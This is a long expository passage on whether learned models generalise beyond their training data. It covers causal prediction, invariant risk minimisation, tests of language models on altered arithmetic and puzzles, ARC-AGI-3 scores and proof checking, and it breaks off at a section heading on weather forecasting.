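The broken barometer also lowers the accuracy of forecasts. After a low reading, the chance of rain is now 66% instead of 80%, so anyone who predicts from the needle will be too confident. Someone who measures the pressure directly can still use the old figures. This suggests a general strategy of predicting only from the direct causes of the target. The argument for it has four premises:

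1. A set of mechanisms produces the data, each setting one variable from its direct causes and some noise.
2. A new environment differs from the old ones because something has changed the mechanisms of some of the features.
3. The mechanism that produces the target stays the same.
4. The features include all the direct causes of the target, and no unmeasured factor affects both these causes and the target.

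The distribution of the target given its direct causes is therefore the same in every environment, so a predictor that has learned this distribution correctly will remain correct in all of them.

If the changes to the features can be as large as one likes, the causal predictor also has the best worst case. It solves

$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\right],$$

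where $Q$ ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the features could produce. A forecaster who gives any weight to the needle can go wrong if someone tampers with it, but one who ignores the needle cannot.

Even with this guarantee, the causal predictor may not be the most accurate one in a particular new environment. If a doctor diagnosed flu only from its causes, such as contact with infected people, and ignored fever, a change in how flu affects temperature would not affect the diagnoses, but the doctor would make many more mistakes in an ordinary winter. The guarantee also depends on having learned the mechanism for the values that will occur. If a cause moves outside the range of the training data, as greenhouse gas levels can in a warming climate, the predictor has to extrapolate like any other fitted function.

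### Invariant risk minimisation

For images, nobody can make a list of causes and pick from it, since the raw features are pixels. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, tries to learn suitable features from several training environments. The model has two parts. A function $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Training solves

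$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The condition requires that the same classifier be the best possible one in every training environment, given the features.

Colour fails this condition in the task with red and green digits because it matches the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, while shape passes because it is equally reliable in both. The exact condition is too hard to optimise, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that applies in any training set where making the model more or less confident would reduce its loss. A colour classifier trained on both sets together is about 85% confident, which is too low for the first set and too high for the second, so it incurs the penalty in both.

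With this penalty, the network scored 66.9% on the test set, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training and 73.0% for the network trained on grey digits. It learned to rely less on colour without seeing any digits from the reversed set, even though the rate at which colour matched the label differed by only ten points between the training sets. The method depends on that difference. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both sets, the condition would not have ruled it out.

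*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares ordinary training (empirical risk minimization) with invariant risk minimization (IRM) theoretically. When the environments differ only in which inputs occur, both methods converge to the same predictor. When the features include effects of the target, or share a hidden cause with it, ordinary training can stay biased no matter how much data it has, while IRM can find the right predictor under the paper's assumptions.

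An engineer also has to decide how strong to make the penalty. Checking accuracy on held-out training digits would lead them to choose no penalty, because relying on colour improves accuracy on those digits. Relying on colour would also improve accuracy if they trained on the first set and checked on the second. The engineer would need test digits, or knowledge that colour is unreliable, to choose the setting that works.

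### Tests on real data

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, released DomainBed, a set of image tasks with a common procedure for training and tuning. They compared IRM and many other special methods with carefully tuned ordinary training. None of the special methods was systematically better than ordinary training, according to the summary in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which adds that a 2023 study found the same pattern in tabular data.

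Nastl and Hardt then tested the more basic idea that causes make better features. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data for each task divided naturally into domains, and they trained models on some domains and tested them on others. They sorted the features by causal role, consulting published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as mainly an effect. They called obesity "arguably causal" because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

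In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were at least as accurate in new domains as models with only the causes, allowing for sampling error. Models with the larger set of arguably causal features also did at least as well as models with the strict set. In seven tasks, models with only the strict causes did little more than predict the most common answer. Adding effects of the target to its causes improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where the researchers could test this. None of the five causal learning methods tested, including IRM, beat standard models with the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough training domains.

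The strict causes were often a very small set. In the task of predicting deaths in hospital, only five of the 7,491 features were strict causes, so part of the result shows that models do better with more information. However, causal predictors were supposed to make up for that disadvantage by losing less accuracy in new domains, and they did not. In seven tasks, models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy. The causal model clearly lost less only in the hospital task, where it simply predicted the most common outcome.

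The researchers also checked whether they might have misclassified some features by testing 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none beat the full set. The exceptions were in a task that predicted whether a student would answer a question correctly, where removing the skill the question tested improved accuracy in new domains. That skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so these exceptions do not support the causal strategy either.

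### Why the causal features lost

Nastl and Hardt think their findings are consistent with the theory, but conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) point out that in three tasks with especially large gaps, many of the supposed causes had the least stable relationship with the target. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. A true and complete set of causes should have had a stable relationship with the target, so either these features had been wrongly labelled as causes or some unmeasured factor also had an effect. Many of the other features hardly shifted, so using them made a model more accurate at little risk.

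Machlanski and colleagues also constructed a case in which the causal predictor wins. They generated data from

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf b^{\top}\mathbf r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the cause, $\mathbf r$ contains the other features, and $s$ is 1 in training. If the features in $\mathbf r$ are independent of $x$ and of each other, the noise has variance 1, and the $\mathbf r$ term also has variance 1, the expected squared errors are as follows.

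| Test data | Cause only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| No shift ($s=1$) | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed relationship ($s=-1$) | 2 | 5 |

Using only the cause is better on average if more than a quarter of future cases come from the reversed setting. How often such reversals happen depends on the application, and the example does not show this. Calling $\mathbf r$ non-causal is also odd, because the formula uses it to produce $y$.

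This reply defends the theory but makes it harder to use. If an unstable relationship shows that a feature was not properly causal, an engineer cannot be sure which features are causal until data arrive from the new environment.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) explains the results by hidden common causes that vary between environments. Suppose that $Y = X - 2U$ plus noise, where $U$ is unmeasured and $X is usually close to $U$. In one region $U$ is 0, so $X$ and $Y$ are both around 0. In another $U$ is 10, so $X$ is around 10 and $Y$ around −10. Within each region, raising $X$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 1, which is its true causal effect. But a line fitted to both regions together slopes downwards.

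In a third region where $U$ is 20, $Y$ will be around −20. A forecaster who uses the true effect of $X$ and a starting value from the first region predicts about 20. The line with the wrong slope predicts about −20, which is correct on average for the region, but it is wrong about how $Y$ varies within the region. Reddy and colleagues show that models can do better by learning relationships specific to each environment. In this example, the average of $X$ in the new region reveals $U$, and a model that uses it can get both the level and the slope right. Other features that carry information about the hidden cause can help in the same way, which would explain why non-causal features are so useful.

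In their 2026 conference presentation *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy and colleagues compared several methods on the three sets of features. The table gives accuracy outside the training distribution. XGBoost combines many decision trees, Group DRO minimises the loss on the training group where it is highest, and VREx penalises differences in loss between environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
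|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Using only the strict causes gave the worst results with every method, but for three of the five methods the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set. With all the features, IRM was somewhat more stable than XGBoost, losing 6.3 points of accuracy outside the training distribution compared with 8.2, but it started from a much lower accuracy.

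Causal knowledge may be more useful when a few labelled examples from the new environment are available. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with plenty of old data and a small new sample. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to feature sets whose relationship to the target may have stayed the same. The learner fits one model per set on the old data and uses the new sample to choose among them.

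Fitting a new model with $d$ features to an excess error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\epsilon$ new examples. Choosing a model from the list can take only on the order of $d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, if one candidate is good enough and clearly better than the rest. Ignoring constants, with 100 features and an excess error of 0.01, that is a few hundred examples instead of 10,000. But if the best two candidates differ in error by less than roughly $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of new examples, no method can reliably tell them apart. Large shifts tend to increase the differences between candidates, so causal knowledge helps most when the environment has changed a lot. The shifts in Nastl and Hardt's tasks may have been too mild for causal features to show an advantage.

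### What a robust agent must have learned

These experiments all start with a causal method and ask whether it generalises. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask the reverse question, whether an agent that generalises well enough must have learned a causal model. They prove that it must, under the following conditions:

- The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, connected by causal mechanisms.
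- The agent makes a decision that does not affect the environment, such as a prediction or a diagnosis.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent knows what has changed, and makes nearly the best decision after every change in a very large set. The set includes changes to any variable, and random mixtures of such changes.

For almost all such environments, an observer who sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal links and probabilities of everything that affects the agent's success. The reconstruction is exact if the agent always makes the best decision, but if its decisions fall slightly short of the best, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall and weak causal links may be missing.

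The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%, and must decide without looking outside. The observer tells it that with probability $q$ someone will set the pressure low, and that otherwise someone will guarantee a dry day. If the chance of rain at low pressure is $b$, the overall chance is $qb$. The agent starts to carry the umbrella when $q$ passes 62.5%, so $b = 0.5/0.625 = 80\%$. For high pressure, the observer replaces the guaranteed dry day with guaranteed rain. The agent stops carrying the umbrella when $q$ passes 55.6%, so the chance of rain at high pressure is 10%.

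The observer can test the needle in the same way. The agent switches at 72.5% whether someone pushes the needle low or high, so the observer estimates a 31% chance of rain in both cases and concludes that the needle has no effect on rain. If the agent were slightly careless and switched at 60% instead of 62.5% in the low-pressure test, the observer would estimate an 83% chance of rain instead of 80%.

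Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt argue that a medical AI system with the same ability must have learned an equally accurate causal model.

The theorem does not imply that today's models have learned a causal model. Models that fail under some shifts, like those described in earlier sections, do not meet its conditions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal only part of the causal structure. The theorem also does not imply that more training will produce a robust agent. If the training data fit two causal models equally well, the agent cannot tell which is right, and the theorem then implies that it cannot be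 fully robust.

Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's decisions across all possible changes contain the same information as a causal model. A huge table listing the best decision for every change would meet this definition without any reasoning about causes. Richens and Everitt cite a network that predicts Othello moves as evidence that real networks can contain something closer to a model. When researchers altered the network's internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to match, even for positions that could not arise in training. But Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello can fail to distinguish between boards that allow the same next moves, so such a record may be incomplete.

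The proof does not cover agents whose actions change the environment, such as a robot or a chess player. Richens and Everitt thought the proof could be extended to such agents, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case.

### Language models and causal questions

Language models learn by predicting text, which seems to place them at the level of seeing. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) uses this to explain why they do badly on questions about what would have happened if circumstances had been different. To answer such a question, a model must recognise that the situation has changed and then reason consistently within the new one. According to the paper, models learn only what happened in the actual situation, because their training data contain nothing else.

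The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out correct causal answers from a language model, because text also contains reports of experiments, instructions and invented stories. For example, the sentence "moving the needle does not change the weather" states a fact about an intervention, and a model can learn it by predicting words. The model may work out a causal answer or repeat one that somebody wrote down. When Richens and Everitt wrote in 2024, language models had the best scores on some causal reasoning benchmarks, but researchers disagreed about whether this counted as causal reasoning.

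Newer tests are designed to measure each level separately. *METER* (2026) contains 4,145 short texts, each with questions at all three levels, so a difference between levels cannot come from using different texts. At the lowest level, the model has to identify causal relations that the text describes, which differs slightly from Pearl's lowest level. The next level introduces a new event. In one example, doctors perform a procedure to open a blocked artery, and the model has to infer that this clears the blockage and restores blood flow. Questions at the highest level change a past event, and the model has to infer how things would have turned out. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this last ability is useful for reviewing medical decisions and finding out why a system failed.

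A right answer to the artery question is weak evidence of reasoning, since many medical texts state that the procedure restores blood flow. Wrong answers are more informative. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that counterfactual reasoning in language models breaks down. But a model can also give a wrong answer because it misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake, and results from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

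A stricter test would make the remembered answer wrong. Suppose a text describes an imaginary world where a barometer's needle controls the weather, and it rains on 80% of the days when the needle is low, whatever made it low. If someone pushes the needle low, the chance of rain is then 80%. A model that repeats the usual lesson about barometers will answer that pushing the needle doesn't change the chance of rain. To answer correctly, it has to apply the rule in the text instead of what it has learned about real barometers.

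## What deductive rules add, and whether language models follow them

The question about the imaginary barometer calls for deduction, because the answer follows from a stated rule. A valid rule works for both familiar and unfamiliar cases, so deduction could in principle avoid many of the failures described so far. But rules also have drawbacks, and researchers disagree about to what extent language models follow them.

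### Why column addition works at any length

To add 478 and 356, a pupil starts with the right-hand column. Since 8 and 6 make 14, the pupil writes 4 and carries 1. In the middle column, 7, 5 and the carried 1 make 13, so the pupil writes 3 and carries 1 again. In the left-hand column, 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8, so the answer is 834.

Every column uses the same step. Number the columns from 0 at the right, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits in column $i$, and let $c_i$ be the carry into it, with $c_0=0$. The pupil finds the digit to write, $s_i$, and the next carry, $c_{i+1}$, from

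$$a_i+b_i+c_i=s_i+10\,c_{i+1}.$$

With ten values for each digit and two for the carry, there are only 200 cases to know. To see why this always gives the right answer, multiply the equation for column $i$ by $10^i$ and add up all $n$ columns. Each carry appears on both sides and cancels, except for the last one:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(a_i+b_i)\,10^i=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}s_i\,10^i+c_n\,10^n.$$

The left side is the true sum, and the right side is the number the pupil has written, with the last carry in front. The argument doesn't depend on $n$, so it holds for 3,000 digits as well as for three.

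A table of remembered sums has no such guarantee. A complete table for numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, and none of them gives the sum of two four-digit numbers. A table for numbers of up to 3,000 digits would need $10^{6000}$ entries.

Someone can know the rule for addition and still make mistakes when applying it. A person who gets each column right 99.9% of the time will get 99.7% of three-digit sums right, but only about 5% of 3,000-digit sums. A low score on long problems is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model doesn't know the rule.

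### What rules cost

Deduction passes on any mistake in its premises. If a scanner reads the 8 in 478 as a 3, column addition gives 829, which is the wrong sum even though every step of the addition is correct. Rocha and colleagues extend this point to systems that combine learned and exact parts. An output inherits the limits of every fitted part that helped produce it, so a logic program that gets its facts from an image classifier will repeat the classifier's mistakes.

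The premises must also be complete. The 200 cases cover every possible column, but nobody has such a list for loans. A rule to refuse anyone who has missed three payments does not cover a newcomer with no payment history. If the bank adds a rule that newcomers with steady jobs always repay, that rule will be wrong for some of them.

Someone or something also has to supply the rules. Rocha and colleagues point out that learned models depend on their designers' choices too, and argue that rule-based and learned systems differ mainly in whether anyone can see and measure this dependence.

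A language model can write its own rules from examples, but poor rules can make its answers worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, gave models a few solved examples of each task. The models either answered the question directly or wrote a rule before seeing the question and then answered it. Writing the rule first lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 73.7% to 61.7% on one collection of reasoning tasks, but raised it from 85.5% to 97.9% on another set of questions. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write rules that led to correct answers. Its accuracy on kinds of task left out of that training rose from 53.3% to 63.0%. The trained model scored 55.6% when it answered without writing a rule, so most of the gain came from the written rules.

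Even true and complete rules may not determine what to do next. The rules of column addition fix every step, but the rules of many puzzles specify only which moves are legal. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) uses a puzzle in which the player turns one 6×6 grid of digits into another by moving rows and columns and rotating small blocks. Each step allows 86 different moves, so there are about $1.6\times10^{23}$ sequences of 12 moves. A program that tried a billion sequences per second would need about five million years to finish. Searching six moves forwards from the start and six backwards from the target leaves about 400 billion sequences in each direction, which is practical, but every two extra moves multiply the work by 86.

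### Must a learned adder fail?

In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation* (Communications of the ACM), Walid Saba imagines two programs that evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). One contains definitions of addition and multiplication. The other has learned from many examples and answers by finding the most similar ones. Saba argues that the second program "will always fail" on expressions outside the distribution of its examples. A correct adder needs a rule that holds for every pair of numbers $m$ and $n$, and he thinks neural networks can only judge similarity and cannot represent such a rule. He concludes that language models of any size will never be capable of planning or other high-level reasoning. He accepts, however, that learned systems may be the best choice for tasks like image recognition.

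The claim about what networks can represent is the weak point in Saba's argument. Delétang and colleagues' recurrent network with a memory tape learned to add from data and worked well on strings much longer than those in training. Saba could reply that people supplied the tape and that most other designs in the same study failed at addition. This evidence supports the weaker claim that learned adders often fail outside their training data, but it doesn't settle whether a particular language model follows rules.

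Researchers can test whether a language model follows a procedure by changing a problem's surface details while keeping the procedure needed to solve it the same. The model should do about as well as before if it follows the procedure, and much worse if it recalls familiar answers.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Addition in base 9 follows the same procedure as ordinary addition, except that the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 36, a pupil adds 7 and 6 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so the pupil writes 4 and carries 1. The answer is 64, compared with 63 in ordinary arithmetic.

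In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 11 tasks, each with an ordinary and an altered version. One task was adding two-digit numbers in several bases. They also asked GPT-4 for the number after a given one, to check that it had understood the base. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when it worked step by step.

| Test | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
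|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Adding, no examples | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Adding, one example | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| Adding, 16 examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but could not reliably add in it. If it had used a general procedure for addition, base 9 should have been about as easy as base 10. However, it did far better than someone guessing two-digit answers, who would be right only about 1% of the time. A few examples also greatly improved its accuracy in base 9, which recall of ordinary sums cannot explain. GPT-4 scored higher in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, and this suggests that practice mattered too.

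In another of the tasks, GPT-4 judged whether a chess opening was legal with 87.8% accuracy, but this fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. It still identified the swapped pieces' positions correctly every time. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models of the time had some general skill but also relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer.

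O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, ran a similar test on newer models. They took short calculations from school problems and applied one of nine altered rules, such as adding 5 to every result, swapping two digits or making the plus sign mean multiplication. Each test set had 405 problems, generated at test time so that no model could have memorised the answers. Prompts stated the rule, gave worked examples, or did both. In about 20% of cases, the ordinary answer happened to be correct under the altered rule too.

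| Model | Rule only | Rule and 512 examples | 512 examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.5% | 72.2% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 81.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 76.9% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 96.4% | 87.2% |

All four models did better with the rule and the examples than with the examples alone, so applying a stated rule was easier for them than working one out. Only GPT-5 did better with 512 examples than with the rule alone.

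GPT-5's score of 83.7% probably understates how well it can follow a clear rule, because some of the questions were ambiguous. For instance, the hint that two digits "were exchanged" leaves unclear whether the digits of the answer change too. They change in the paper's table of rules but not in its sample prompt, and only some prompts included a note clarifying this. The instructions also told every model to answer in decimal numbers only, which is confusing when the rule changes the base. Worked examples would remove this ambiguity, and GPT-5 made few mistakes when given both the rule and examples.

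The smaller models had more trouble overriding what they had learned. When Qwen2.5 72B had to infer the rule, many of its mistakes were correct answers in ordinary arithmetic. More examples made such mistakes rarer for most rules, but the model then made more errors applying the new rule. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 7B on eight of the rules and tested it on the ninth. Its accuracy rose by 31.3 points when the new rule was to negate the result, but fell by 25.5 points when the rule was to exchange two digits. It gained little or nothing on most of the other rules. The training did not produce a general skill of inferring rules, at least in a model of this size.

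The study includes no model from 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its scores may be a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would do, since those models are much stronger on other tests. The gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 shows how much results on altered arithmetic can depend on the model.

### School problems with new numbers

Changing the numbers in a word problem is a milder alteration, because the rules of arithmetic stay the same. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also has harder versions with one or two more conditions, and versions with a clause that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. The table shows three of the 25 models tested, including o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

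| Problems | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| New names and numbers | 79.1% | 94.9% | 92.7% |
| One more condition | 68.1% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Two more conditions | 41.8% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Irrelevant clause | 22.3% | 63.1% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers had little effect on the strongest models' scores. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they did on average on the new versions, which could mean the originals had leaked into the training data. But a score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and every model answered the same 100 originals, so the 21 results are not independent. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under a test their critics prefer.

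The effect of irrelevant clauses is not due to chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Some models did no better when shown eight worked solutions to the same problem without the extra clause, although others improved a lot.

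Mirzadeh and colleagues take these failures as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. The failures do look like the result of a shortcut, because nearly every number in an ordinary school problem matters, so a model can learn to use them all. But a pupil might also assume that a question mentions small kiwis for a reason, and without scores from pupils the test cannot show how far the models fall short of people. The models tested also date from 2024, and even among those, o1-preview did about as well with two extra conditions as with none. That result counts against the view that every language model breaks down as problems get longer.

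### Sums without written steps

Right and wrong answers are indirect evidence of how a model calculates. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, as they completed short calculations such as 226 − 68. They found which parts of the network mattered by replacing some of the values inside a model with values from a different calculation and measuring how much the answer changed.

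In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on these calculations. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as simple heuristics. For example, one neuron activated when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range.

Many rough rules can together pick out one answer. Suppose one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results ending in 8, and a third for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also satisfies the third. The model can give the right answer even though no neuron does the subtraction. These rules do more than recall memorised sums, but there is no reason to expect them to work for numbers outside the ranges that the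 neurons cover.

However, the models had to give each answer in a single step. A pupil doing column addition also remembers that 8 and 6 make 14, and follows a procedure only to move from one column to the next. A model could likewise use heuristics for single columns and write out the carries, which would work for numbers of any length if it made few enough mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues' findings therefore do not show whether models that write out their steps follow a procedure.

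### Written reasoning and long puzzles

A language model can also write steps that have the form of an argument without following its rule. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained language models from scratch in an artificial setting, so they knew what the training data contained. They then tested the models with changes to the task, length or format. The models' reasoning broke down when these changes took them outside the training distribution, and the researchers call such reasoning a "brittle mirage".

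Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that written steps do not guarantee extrapolation, but the result may depend on how the models were trained. When Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a small transformer by rewarding only correct final answers, it learned a procedure that worked beyond its training examples. Commercial models also learn from far more varied data than Zhao and colleagues' models did.

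A better-known dispute concerns commercial reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without a long reasoning trace, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. They used four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero, so the traces had only raised the size at which the models failed. Giving the models a procedure to follow did not prevent this failure.

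One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n-1$ moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that Anthropic's model Claude Opus mostly wrote, argues that such tests fail to distinguish reasoning from typing out the moves. It recommends accepting other forms of solution, which could include a short program that prints the moves.

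Occasional slips could produce much the same collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will solve seven disks in 88% of attempts and 10 disks in 36%, but 15 disks almost never, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. Slips would also explain the collapse when the model is given the procedure. But neither slips nor a limit on output easily explains why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles. The reply suggests that the models could, to some extent, detect their own limits, but they may simply have stopped early without doing so, and the scores cannot show which happened.

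The objection about another puzzle, River Crossing, is easier to settle. Several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a boat for $k$ people can take $N$ pairs across only if $k\ge4$ or $N\le2k-1$. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so failing to solve it is not the model's error. The Apple researchers later limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs, which removes the impossible cases but does not explain the collapse on the other puzzles.

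### Puzzles designed to be new

Qi and colleagues created new grid puzzles that avoid the problem with River Crossing. They started from a random board and applied a known series of moves, so every puzzle has at least one solution. They trained seven transformers, with up to 88 million parameters, on 30 million puzzles of one to nine moves. The networks had to write a sequence of moves, which the researchers ran to check whether it reached the target.

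The largest network solved 79.6% of new puzzles made in the same way as the training puzzles, but with up to 12 moves. A second set had the same range of lengths but more combinations of moves that largely cancel out, so the start and target boards can look similar even when many moves separate them. The network solved 55.3% of these, and 15.8% of those with 9 to 12 moves. The gap between the two sets also appeared at lengths that occurred in training, so length alone does not explain it.

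In one variation, Qi and colleagues limited how much the moves interfered with one another, and in another they gave the network every move except the last. Each change brought the success rate back to about the level of the first test. The networks could therefore handle long sequences and new boards, but had trouble planning when moves interacted in unusual ways. These were small networks trained on a single puzzle, and they wrote their solutions without trying out any moves. A language model that can write down intermediate boards may do better.

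The strongest recent evidence that large models can handle new puzzles comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the ARC puzzles. It places solvers in unfamiliar interactive environments, where they have to find out the rules by acting. People can solve all the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model score was 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. By July the best score had reached 30.2%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

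This rise is hard to reconcile with the claim that learned systems always fail outside their training data, since the environments in the scored test are not public. But the developers may have trained their models on many similar puzzles, which would make the hidden environments less new to the models than they look. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the training data, and the CLIP experiments showed how much similar training examples can matter.

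The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the environment and manages what it can refer back to. The 62.7% comes from the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, the same model, Astra, scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Many of its failures on the standard harness therefore cannot have come from a complete inability to infer the rules. They may have come from losing track of what it had already found out.

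### Proposing and checking

A system can combine a learned model with exact rules by having the model propose answers and a separate program check them. A proof checker, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A valid proof passes whether the model produced it by careful reasoning, a lucky guess, or a partly memorized pattern.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Readers do not have to trust the model's reasoning where the checker has accepted a proof. The other manuscripts lack this check, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, The Next Web, 2026).

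If the theorems are new, the checked proofs show that a learned system can produce long, valid deductions that nobody had written before. They do not show how often the model fails, because they cover only the problems it solved. A valid proof also does not show how far the method was from the training data. A new theorem may follow from a familiar technique, so readers need to know the existing literature to judge how original the proof is.

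A checker also covers only what people have stated formally. Suppose a mathematician means to state a theorem about even numbers but mistakenly writes one about numbers that are both even and odd. The checker will then accept a proof of any conclusion about them, because no such numbers exist. Tests on examples are even weaker, because a wrong program can pass them all, as some of Li and colleagues' ARC programs did.

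A program interpreter can carry out steps that a model performs unreliably. A model that makes mistakes in 3,000-digit sums can write a short program for column addition, and the interpreter applies the same step to every column. This separates having the rule from applying it, which the Tower of Hanoi test did not do. The program can still be wrong, so someone has to test it or prove it correct.

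A language model can also leave the search to a solver, a program that looks for an answer meeting stated conditions. The model then only has to translate the puzzle into those conditions correctly. In River Crossing with six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat is on one of two banks, so there are at most $2^{13}=8{,}192$ arrangements. A solver can follow every legal crossing from the start and show that none leads to a solution.

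When the model has to find the answer itself, checking cannot help unless one of its proposals is right. Five hundred independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer if each has a 1% chance of success, but will include one only about 0.05% of the time if each has a one-in-a-million chance. Qi and colleagues also let their largest network propose eight solutions to each puzzle and counted a success if any of them worked. On the hardest puzzles, this raised the success rate from 15.8% to 21.3%.

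Repeated failure also does not show that a problem has no solution. A program that only checks proposed crossings would reject every attempt at River Crossing with six pairs, which has no solution, just as it would reject a poor model's attempts with five pairs, which has one. Exhaustive search can tell these cases apart because the puzzle has few arrangements, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof.

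## Weather forecasting: learned models against physics

Weather forecasting is one of the few fields where researchers can compare models fitted to past examples with models that calculate from physical laws every day. Both predict temperatures, winds and storms, and observations show within days which was closer. Record heat and exceptional storms also test how well the learned models extrapolate beyond their training data, and researchers can create further tests by leaving storms out of that data.

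### Two ways to calculate a forecast

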